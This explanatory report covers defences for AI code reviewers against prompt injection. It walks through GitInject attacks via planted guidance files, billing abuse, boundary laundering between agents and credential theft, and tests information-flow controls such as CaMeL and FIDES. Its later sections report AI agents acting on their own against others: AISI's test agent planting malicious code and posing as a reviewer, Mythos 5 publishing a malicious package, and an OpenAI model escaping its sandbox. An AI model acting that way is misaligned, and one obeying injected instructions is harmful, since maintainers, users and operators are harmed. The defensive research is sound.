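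Restoring or deleting particular files relies on a list of what to forbid, so it has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the vendor decides which files count as instructions and keeps adding more. Gemini CLI now loads custom commands from another type of settings file, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test whether attackers could use these features, but a filter for Markdown files would miss both the settings files and the tools.

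If the model follows only accepted instructions, developers can't try out new guidance in a pull request. Maintainers also have to read changes to guidance files carefully, because once they merge a bad one, it will affect every later review.

#### Analyse without secrets

The analysis job should hold nothing worth stealing, because neither hiding a secret from one tool nor using a read-only mode is enough to protect it. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but that its file-reading tool didn't have the same protection. OpenAI's *codex-action* warns that in read-only mode Codex can't change files or use the network directly, but could still read the OpenAI key if it can reach the memory of the process that handles it. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* therefore advises running Codex without administrator rights.

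A more thorough solution is to keep the key in a different container. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this arrangement in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs coding agents in GitHub's pipelines. The agent sends its model requests to a proxy, and only the proxy has the key. This prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. GitHub's *Security Architecture* cautions that the proxy doesn't separately authenticate code already running in the agent's container, so hijacked code might still run up the owner's bill.

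GitHub describes a trade-off between keeping secrets from agents and keeping the agents useful, because coding work needs compilers, scripts and other tools from the host machine. As a compromise, it gives the agent read-only access to the host's files, with selected folders blanked out. A reviewer that only searches and reads code doesn't need most of this access.

#### Hand over a fixed-format result

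The model should answer in a short form that an ordinary program can check. The form might allow up to ten findings, each with the name of a changed file, a line number, one of four severity levels and an explanation of up to 500 characters. The posting job rejects any answer that doesn't fit the form. This job never runs the model or the stranger's code, so it can safely hold a token.

The check matters because the stranger can still influence the result after the work is split. Wang and colleagues call an attack "Prompt-to-Script" when outside text shapes the model's answer and a later script acts on that answer. Even a correctly formatted answer can be harmful if the script uses it to choose a command, a file to change or a person to notify. The posting job should use the explanation only as text for display.

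#### Issue short-lived, narrow credentials

The posting job needs only permission to comment on this repository. GitHub's permissions are broader than that. The one its Agentic Workflows use to add a comment also allows creating issues and changing labels, so the job's own code has to enforce the limit of one comment. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* making the default token read-only and granting extra permissions explicitly in the workflow file.

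Credentials should also expire quickly. If Cline's publishing token had lasted only one hour, it would have expired even though the company failed to revoke it.

#### Keep release jobs and caches apart

Release jobs should run on separate machines and load nothing that a review job could have written. In the Cline case, Khan advised against using caches in any job with publishing secrets, since the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time. Cline removed the caches from those jobs.

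GitHub now limits workflows started by the privileged pull-request trigger to read-only access to the main branch's cache, unless the owner opts out. GitHub's guide describes this restriction only for that trigger, and Cline's bot started from an issue, so a project shouldn't rely on the restriction for every auditor.

The Cline case also shows that an approval requirement can fail if there is a second way to publish. The company told Khan that it already required a maintainer's approval for production releases. But the tokens for its nightly builds could publish to the same places. Khan recommended a separate package name and publisher account for nightly builds, so that a stolen nightly token can't be used to change the version most people use.

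#### Require a person to approve merging

Separation of privilege matters most when code is merged. The auditor can recommend a change, but a maintainer should have to approve it, and the auditor's approval shouldn't count towards the required number. OpenAI recommends starting automated security reviews with advisory comments.

GitHub's newer options make it easier to remove this safeguard. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists an experimental option that lets agents merge pull requests once certain policy checks pass. Another option lets an agent approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission. If a project enabled that option for an AI reviewer, a hijacked model could approve runs that a person was meant to check.

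### How far GitHub's design goes

GitHub's Agentic Workflows follow most of these steps, and projects can use them for tasks including code review. The agent has read-only permissions and can only request actions, such as adding a comment. After it finishes, fixed rules check which requests the owner allowed and how many the agent made, and remove secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent, with no write access, looks for leaked secrets and malicious patches and can stop the run. Separate jobs then carry out the approved requests, each with permissions for its own type of request.

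By default, a run can post one general comment and up to ten comments on particular lines. GitHub says this way of handling writes adds one job to each run. GitHub also logs network traffic, model requests and tool calls at the boundaries between components, which gives investigators a record from outside the agent's container.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (July 2026) reported a failure of this design, in which researchers at Noma Security extracted data from private repositories by posting one issue in a public repository. The workflow was handling issues, not auditing code, but a reviewer that can read private repositories and post public comments could leak data in the same way. Withholding write access doesn't prevent this, so the reviewer's read access should also be limited to the repository under review.

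### What GitInject's countermeasures achieved

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these restrictions on GitHub against nine of their eleven attacks. They left out the two that arrive through issues, because the restrictions apply to pull requests. To measure how much the restrictions hindered legitimate work, they also gave the reviewers five harmless tasks: review vulnerable code, find missing tests, handle a false alarm about a secret, verify a security fix and notice outdated documentation. They ran every scenario five times under each configuration.

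| Countermeasure | Attacks still succeeding (of 9) | Useful tasks kept (of 5) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Don't store the repository credential on disk | 6 | 5 | Four attacks that mislead the reviewer, theft of the Gemini key, the billing attack |
| Restrict the model's tools | 5 | 4 | Four attacks that mislead the reviewer, the billing attack |
| Remove Markdown files from the fetched code | 3 | 4 | Both attacks through the request text, the billing attack |
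| Refuse authors outside a trusted list | 0 | 4 | None in this test |
| Give the reviewer advisory permissions only | 9 | 4 | Everything, but the reviewer can't merge by itself |
| Cheap combination: the first three measures | 2 | 4 | Misleading the reviewer through the request text, the billing attack |
| Full set: the cheap combination plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | None in this test |

Not storing the repository credential is the easiest choice, since it takes one line and caused no tasks to fail. It stopped the three attacks that depended on finding the GitHub token on the runner's disk.

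Two attacks got through all three measures, so the combination did not stop them. Tool restriction stopped all three attacks that the credential setting stopped, so the setting added no coverage to the combination in this test. The setting is still a useful backup because the token won't be there if a file-reading tool can read more than expected, as Microsoft found with Anthropic's.

Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each broke one task, and doing both still broke only one. The two measures probably broke the same task, which Isbarov and colleagues say needs a shell.

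Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used a configuration file, but it also keeps legitimate documentation changes out of the review. Giving the model guidance from the main branch and supplying the proposed change as text should stop the same six attacks while keeping documentation changes in the review, but the researchers didn't test this.

Advisory permissions look useless in the table because an attack counted as successful if the token leaked or the reviewer missed the flaw, whether or not anyone merged the change. These permissions still prevent a misled reviewer from merging the flaw without anyone else's approval, which is an important protection for the project's users.

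#### Why zero doesn't mean safe

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders, and the filter never starts the model for an outsider. The result therefore doesn't show how the reviewer handles a malicious pull request. The filter wouldn't stop an attack from a trusted contributor's stolen account, or one made through a guidance file that the project merged before turning the filter on.

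For many open-source projects, the loss is also greater than two tasks out of five suggests. If most pull requests come from outsiders, the full set blocks most of the work that the maintainers wanted help with, including review of the changes they have least reason to trust. GitHub made the same choice in its Agentic Workflows. Its *Security Best Practices* says that workflows started by pull requests block forks unless the owner allows them.

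A maintainer can instead approve each outside run before it starts. OWASP advises requiring such approval for every outside contributor, since someone who needs approval only once can submit a harmless typo fix first and an attack later. But approval only determines whether the model runs. Isbarov and colleagues note that once a maintainer approves a malicious pull request, the model faces the same attack as before.

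The billing attack needs a different limit, because the model costs money even without tools. A project can check the size of a request before calling the model, though this may reject some large, legitimate requests. GitHub's Agentic Workflows cut off incoming text at 0.5 MB, but that is nearly eight times the longest description GitHub accepts, so this limit wouldn't shorten the attacker's text. They also have a daily spending limit that caps the bill by stopping the agent from starting, but an attacker might use up the allowance and leave honest contributors without a review.

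### What permissions can't fix

A reviewer with no shell, network access, credentials or permission to merge can still be wrong about the code, so restricting tools stopped none of GitInject's four attacks on the reviewer's judgement.

GitHub's second AI agent probably wouldn't help much either. By default, it checks the first agent's output for leaked secrets, malicious patches and policy violations, and a review that omits one flaw contains none of these. A project can add its own instructions or conventional scanners to this stage, and a scanner that recognises the omitted flaw could catch it.

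The person who approves the merge is therefore the main protection, but only if they make their own judgement. If the maintainer skims a change because the AI found nothing, an attacker who deceives the AI also gets past the maintainer. The posting job can reduce this risk by running a plain program that lists any guidance files or security-related code in the pull request. The maintainer would then see that a stranger had tried to change the reviewer's instructions, even if the review looked normal.

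### Does a tester need access to the real system?

A model testing a program has to build it, log in, send it hostile input and sometimes take control of the machine. Teams may reasonably object to limiting this access, because the model could then only guess which flaws are real.

But it rarely needs that access to the live system. The team can give it administrator rights on a copy with invented customer data, test accounts and a stand-in for the payment processor, then delete the copy when the test ends. GitInject's throwaway repositories and Khan's copy of the Cline repository served the same purpose.

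A tester can also stop once it has enough proof. Isbarov and colleagues projected the cost of 100 billing attacks from the runs they had measured, so they didn't need to submit all 100.

The copy has to behave like the original, which the simulators in the GitInject study didn't do. A good copy uses a real runner and working credentials, but the credentials belong to accounts that control nothing of value.

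Too much access can even make the results less accurate. GitInject's release-label attack worked only from the owner's account, so a tester with the owner's rights would have reported a serious flaw that no stranger could exploit. A tester should normally attack the copy with the access a real attacker would have.

Some flaws appear only in the live system, perhaps because the team forgot to copy a firewall setting to the test system. The owner can then allow a short test against named addresses, using a low-privilege account while someone watches. If the test would reach the real payment processor, the team also needs that company's permission.

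## Can untrusted code be kept from steering the auditor's actions?

Untrusted code can mostly be kept from steering the auditor's actions. The harness can track where each piece of text came from and refuse a privileged action once untrusted text might have influenced it. This doesn't protect the auditor's verdict on the code, which has to depend on the untrusted text.

Under information-flow control, an auditor loses permissions when it reads something less trustworthy, instead of keeping fixed permissions for the whole run.

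### The labelling rule

The harness labels every input according to how far the operator trusts its source. The simplest scheme has two labels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted. The maintainers' prompt gets a 1 and a stranger's pull request gets a 0. Anything the model produces inherits the lowest label among its inputs:

label(result) = min(label(input 1), ..., label(input n))

Every action has a required label, and the harness allows the action only if

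min(label(context), label(arguments)) ≥ required(action)

The context is everything in the model's input when it makes the request, and the arguments are the details of the request, such as a file name or a recipient. The whole context counts because nobody can reliably tell which words led to the request. An ordinary program outside the model makes the comparison, so clever wording can't change the result.

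*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adds a second label, for secrecy, that lists the people who may read a piece of data. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read text based on both.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) traces this idea to Biba's 1977 integrity model, which forbids a program to read anything less trusted than itself. An auditor can't follow that restriction because its job is to read strangers' code. The rule above instead lets it read the code but lowers the auditor's label when it does.

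### One audit, step by step

Suppose an AI reviewer runs in a badly designed pipeline that also holds a publishing credential. The maintainers decide that anyone's text may influence a comment on a public pull request, but only trusted text may influence a release.

| Step | Label of the context | Label required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model receives the maintainers' prompt | 1 | None | No action yet |
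| 2. It asks to fetch the stranger's change | 1 | 0 | Allowed |
| 3. It reads the change | Falls to 0 | None | No action yet |
| 4. It drafts a comment | 0 | None | The draft gets a 0 |
| 5. It asks to post the draft on the pull request | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| 6. It asks to use the publishing credential | 0 | 1 | Refused |

The harness refuses step 6 even if the change is an honest typo fix. This doesn't hinder the review, because a reviewer has no reason to publish. A maintainer who wants a release can start a new session that reads only the prompt and accepted code.

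The secrecy label could also block step 5. If the model had read a private design document, only that document's readers would be allowed to see the draft, so the harness would refuse to post it in public.

The rule guards against outside influence, but a model can also overreach on its own. The rule wouldn't stop the model from using the credential at step 2, before it had read anything untrusted.

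### CaMeL: plan first, read later

After step 3, the model in the example can't do anything that requires trust. That is fine for a reviewer but too limiting for an agent with more to do. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern to get around this limit. A privileged model chooses the actions and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and has no tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model sees the user's request and writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and hands untrusted text to the quarantined model. The interpreter also tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and a policy uses those tags to allow or deny each tool call.

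For a code review, the program might fetch the change, ask the quarantined model for findings and post them on that pull request. Text a stranger puts in the change can alter the findings, and perhaps which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that uses a credential.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on five models. The tests used a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work such as email and banking and hides attacks in the data. A lead agent delegated to specialised ones. Each model faced 949 attacks per configuration. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The researchers had set no policies on tool calls, so the improvement came from fixing the plan in advance.

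All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. The first agent correctly treated a web page as untrusted, then pasted text from it into a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it. Audit products that divide a review among several agents need the same separation. Without it, one agent could copy malicious instructions from a pull request into its summary, and another could follow them.

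The protection makes agents less useful. On a second benchmark, of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that designs that plan first suit software engineering less well, because the agent has to keep inspecting results and changing its approach. A fixed plan would probably work for a reviewer with a fixed routine, but it would be much harder for a tester to use, because a tester chooses each experiment based on the last one.

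### FIDES: hide only what would lower the label

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns something that would lower the context's label, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The main model can also open the variable, but this lowers the context's label, and the harness then blocks actions that require a trusted context.

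Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and its planted attacks. The table shows the attacks they judged successful and the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The "basic" agent doesn't hide anything in variables.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, rule off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
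| Basic, rule on | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rule off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, rule on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rule stopped every attack with either agent, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness in every task category except travel. Some of the remaining task failures are arguably correct behavior, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. An attacker who planted a CLAUDE.md would want a reviewer to do the same.

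The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real operator has to guess which fields an attacker will use. AgentDojo also missed most of the attacks that worked on GitInject's live pipelines, so a zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a real runner is safe.

The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the hidden data, as with Hugging Face's download counts.

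### Simpler patterns for a reviewer

A team can get part of this protection without tracking labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper compares the designs by argument and reports no attack or completion rates.

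Apart from the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach of writing a program first, the most useful design for an audit is map-reduce. A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each file and returns an answer in a fixed form, and a final step combines the answers. In a pull request audited this way, a malicious file could corrupt the findings about itself but not those about other files. But many flaws involve several files, and a model that sees only one may miss them.

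Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a coding assistant, which in their safest design never sees outside code. Instead, a quarantined model converts the code into a strictly formatted description of its functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. That description is enough for an assistant that only needs to call a library, but not for an auditor, because the flaw is usually in the code it leaves out.

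### Fewer approvals

Many agents ask a person before every consequential action, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often an agent has to interrupt someone. Its agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

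On AgentDojo with o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals across its completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES at 75.7%. With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needs permission for every consequential action.

PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which raises its label to trusted. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving each task. This would be of little use in AI code review, because a maintainer would have to read the whole pull request before endorsing it, which is the work the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

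Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. On GitLab, attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of tests, depending on the model, and never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the agent's task was to post a comment or upvote something, which it could do without reading the untrusted text, while an auditor has to read the untrusted code it reviews.

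### A defence tested on coding agents

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all assume that the agent's tools are trustworthy, but an auditor that runs a project's tests can't assume that the tests are. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead intercepts the requests that running programs make to the operating system, such as to delete a file or open a connection. Fixed rules decide the common cases, and a language model judges the rest by how necessary and how safe they look for the task. A refused request fails with a permission error, and the agent can carry on.

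Joos and Pradel combined 340 attacks with real bug-fixing tasks, so their test is closer than AgentDojo to the work of an auditor that writes patches. Some attacks used prompt injection, and others were hidden in a tool, a script already on the machine or the project's own tests. The AgentBouncer defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%, or 36 attacks. With it, the agent solved about as many tasks as before (72.9% against 71.5%), but took 47 seconds longer on each. A rival defence blocked about as many attacks, but the agent completed only about 1% of its tasks with it.

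AgentBouncer relies on a model's judgement, so it can't offer the same kind of guarantee as information-flow control, but it can catch harmful behaviour in a program that the agent had good reason to run.

### Labels on GitHub

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for labels in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. GitHub's tool server can mark content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private ones as trusted and private. An agent that has read both can't post to a public page without approval, which blocks the GitHub attack that Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta. Not every tool supports the labels yet. Content marked as trusted may also be unsafe, since companies often copy outside code into their private repositories.

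GitHub's Agentic Workflows use trust levels to filter out content before the agent sees it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by text from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then text from other contributors. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends that code-review agents see only merged code. A scanner can follow that advice, but an agent that reviews incoming pull requests can't, because they aren't merged until after the review.

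According to GitHub, the default for public repositories is slightly looser and also admits text from owners, members and collaborators. A maintainer can let a stranger's pull request through by adding a designated label. The model then receives the stranger's text unfiltered, as it does when a maintainer approves an outside run. GitHub Next says the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories because the system tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them.

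### Can a code reviewer satisfy the Rule of Two?

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that a team can apply without any special software. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check. The list resembles the lethal trifecta, but property C also includes making changes, so the test covers damage as well as theft.

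A model that reviews strangers' pull requests can't avoid reading untrusted input. If it also posts its own comments, it has to work without access to sensitive data or systems. This is feasible on a public project if the team keeps the repository token and the model's API key out of the model's session.

Private code is harder to handle because a reviewer that reads both a company's private repository and an outside contractor's changes has access to private data (B) and takes in untrusted input (A). A person should therefore approve its comments before anyone outside the company can see them. If only employees write the code, the company may be able to remove A instead. Meta's example of an internal coding agent does this by filtering its data by author. Open-source code copied into the repository would have to go through the same filter.

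The Rule of Two protects the operator better than it protects third parties. Meta says that an injection has "no meaningful impact" on an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state or communicate externally, but has no access to anything sensitive. The operator may lose nothing, but an auditor with an open internet connection and no secrets satisfies the rule and could still send malicious code to somebody else's project, as the agent in AISI's test did.

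### Why the verdict stays untrusted

Under the labelling rule, a verdict on a stranger's code always gets a 0, because the code is one of its inputs. If merging requires a 1, the auditor's approval is never enough, and a person has to decide. That is a sensible policy, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can still trick the quarantined model into writing an empty summary, even though the main model's actions are safe. Their count of successful attacks excludes those that only changed the text of an answer without affecting the agent's actions or leaking anything. This is reasonable for an office assistant, but for an auditor it leaves out the attack that matters most, in which a flawed change gets a clean review.

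Restricting the form of the answer doesn't solve this either. In FIDES, a policy can let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data guide an important action, on the grounds that an attacker controls only one bit of information. But "is this change safe to merge?" is also a yes-or-no question, so an attacker needs only that one bit to get a harmful change approved.

### Why use both tracking and training?

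Training a model to resist injection can improve the verdict itself, since a model that ignores instructions in the code it audits is more likely to report a flaw. Recent models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1.

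Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't mean it is immune, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. Adaptive attackers do much better. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time and got past 12 other defences about as easily.

An example with invented numbers shows what each approach contributes. Suppose a project receives 1,000 malicious pull requests. Half try to make the reviewer use a publishing credential, and half try to get it to approve a flawed change. A poorly trained model falls for 30% of them and a well-trained one for 1%. The harness labels everything correctly.

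| Protection | Credentials misused | Flawed changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 150 | 150 |
| Training only | 5 | 5 |
| Tracking only | 0 | 150 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

Training alone isn't enough, because five misused credentials could be a disaster if the package is popular. Tracking alone leaves the review nearly useless against a determined attacker. Each approach can also compensate for some of the other's errors. For example, if the harness wrongly marks a copied open-source file as trusted, a well-trained model may still ignore the instructions inside it.

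Tracking also reduces performance less in better models. In tests on professional tasks by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL lowered the completion rate of the two strongest models by 13.4 points, compared with an average of 21.6 points across all five models.

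## How can a software project protect itself from someone else's auditor?

A software project can decide what it accepts from strangers, who may publish its releases, and how soon it installs other projects' releases. It has no control over the sandbox, permissions or model of an auditor that somebody else runs. Most of these defences are older than AI agents and also work against human attackers. The law helps less, because it requires some companies to report serious incidents to regulators but rarely requires them to warn the project they harmed.

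### Stopping a bad contribution

A project's first defense against an outsider's change is its rules for contributors. Rules that depend on honesty stop very little. At curl, for example, reporters stopped admitting that they used AI. A project can protect itself better with rules that software enforces. It can count only its own maintainers' approvals, so a fake reviewer like the one in AISI's test has no formal say in a merge. It can also keep strangers' issues away from any agent that has tools, so instructions like those AISI's agent hid for bug-sorting bots would not reach an agent that could act on them.

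These rules can't help when the attacker contributes nothing to the project. Mythos 5 published its malicious PyPI package under a name that nobody had registered, so no maintainer could refuse it. A company can prevent this by registering every package name in its own documents.

The next defence is to have a person read the change. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that a maintainer refused the malicious code in AISI's test. Reading works less well on subtle flaws, and maintainers busy with AI-written bug reports have less time to review changes. Maintainers should also give little weight to praise from new accounts, because one agent can create several accounts.

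Someone can open a suspicious change or package in an isolated environment that holds no credentials. Willison (2026) links to an example from March, in which Claude downloaded a fresh copy of a malicious LiteLLM release into a container, confirmed that it contained harmful code and suggested reporting it to PyPI. Isolation would also have protected the security company whose scanner ran Mythos 5's package where it could reach the company's credentials. Isolation protects only the person or company that opens the code, unless they warn others.

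### How LiteLLM lost control of its release pipeline

Someone with stolen publishing credentials can release code without a maintainer accepting it. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project moved its releases to a private repository after the March compromise and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives a recognised pipeline a short-lived credential for each release. The project also required approval from an account tied to one office laptop before publication. Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped the March releases and Cline's unauthorised one.

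On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM. The maintainers wrote that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" it (LiteLLM, *What we are changing after October 21*). No AI code auditor was involved, and Neely (2026) writes in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that the incident involved no AI model at all. But the attacker got in through a platform that LiteLLM used to run coding agents.

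The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes the main findings of LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, published on 23 October. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing the agent platform's master key in a public repository. The team noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that let agents file pull requests. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.

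The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. On 21 October, the attacker overrode the protections on LiteLLM's code and pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm (the real one is BerriAI/litellm). Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

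Early reports, including Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), described LiteLLM's first theory that the tokens had leaked through logs of Claude Code's traffic. LiteLLM has since marked parts of that account as inaccurate or incomplete.

Cancelling the master key in May would have blocked this route. If the agents' token had allowed only pull requests, the attacker could have done much less with it. Keeping the laptop rule might also have helped, although someone with owner rights may have been able to remove it. Requiring two approvals adds little protection when one thief can hold both approvers' tokens.

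The malicious package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the matching container images were available for about two and a half hours. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. As in March, the number of downloads isn't the number of victims.

### Fixed versions and a waiting period

A project can pin its dependencies, which means naming an exact version of each instead of taking the newest. This would have kept a project on its existing version of LiteLLM in both March and October. A version label isn't always enough, because attackers may move it to different code, as they did with Trivy's. A hash, which is a short value calculated from a file's contents, is safer because a pipeline that checks it will reject a substituted file.

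Pinning doesn't help when a maintainer moves the pin to a malicious version. A project can reduce that risk with a waiting period, refusing any release less than, for example, one day old.

| Malicious release | Time available | Would a one-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | About 1 hour | Yes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
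| Trivy, 19 March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes for the new version, but not for old tags that the attackers moved |
| Cline's command-line program | About 8 hours | Yes |
| "fabrice", an imitation of the Python library "fabric" | About 3 years | No |

OpenNET's *Каталог PyPI внедрил новую систему проверки подлинности пакетов* reports that the PyPI package "fabrice" went unnoticed from 2021 and got more than 37,000 downloads.

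Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody else examines it first. In October, a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious LiteLLM version 27 minutes after it reached PyPI, and PyPI quarantined it 77 minutes later. If nobody had looked, waiting a day would only have postponed the infection. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a project needs a way to check urgent ones and install them sooner.

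Anyone who installed a bad release has to replace their credentials as well as the package. Wiz saw the October attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the theft, according to Help Net Security. Removing the package can also do harm, because the malicious files ran whenever Python started, including when a user ran Python's own package installer to remove them.

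### What a signed build record proves

A signed build record documents where a package file came from. PyPI has supported such records since 2024. According to OpenNET, the publisher's pipeline proves its identity to an outside service and can then sign with a short-lived key. The signature ties the file to a repository, a workflow and a particular version of the code. A public log makes later tampering with the records detectable.

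The older signing system relied on developers' own long-lived keys, and an audit found that it barely worked. The auditors could confirm only 36% of the 1,069 keys that developers used on PyPI since 2020, and the confirmed keys covered 0.3% of the signed files.

Early evidence suggests that the attackers who targeted LiteLLM in March uploaded the files directly. If so, build records would have exposed the attack, because those files would have had no valid record from the official pipeline. However, the records would have protected only users whose tools rejected files without a valid record.

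In October the official pipeline did the work, so the signature was genuine. A user who wants more than that should accept a file only if all of these are true:

- The signature is valid and matches the file.
- The repository in the record is exactly the one the user expects.
- The workflow is the project's normal release workflow.
- The code version belongs to the history that the project's maintainers have reviewed.

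The October release passed the first check and would have failed the second. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed the lookalike repository as the source. Its name differed from the right one by a single hyphen, which a person could easily overlook but a program comparing the two names would catch.

LiteLLM suggested a weaker check for its container images. In the release notes for an earlier version, it tells users to confirm that the project's key signed the image, a check the malicious image would presumably have passed. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no longer a stored key to steal. But a user who checks only that LiteLLM's own workflow made the signature could still accept a release built from the wrong source.

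Auditing the project's source code wouldn't have found the malware either, even if an AI scanner had read every line. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that the official code for that version on GitHub was clean. Someone could have caught the difference by rebuilding the package from the official code and comparing the files, or by auditing the published package itself.

### Who has to warn the project?

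OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents and almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. AISI briefed authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it stopped its tests. Three EU laws already in force set some deadlines.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
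| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of a digital product, after a severe security incident or when attackers exploit a flaw in it | A national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
| General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation responsible for personal data, after a breach | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority |

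None of these laws directly requires the operator of an AI code auditor to warn the maintainers of a project the auditor attacked. The AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A malicious pull request that a maintainer rejects may therefore not qualify, even if the same agent goes on to target other projects.

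The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. The act counts an incident as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product, and the October LiteLLM compromise fits that description well. A company that sells such software in the EU would probably have to report it and tell affected users. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity aren't manufacturers under the act, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties.

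From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This should get more scanner findings to the right people, but it will also send more reports to maintainers who already have too many.

US law also has gaps. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, writes that the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered reporting requirements under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Hugging Face itself reported the breach to law enforcement.

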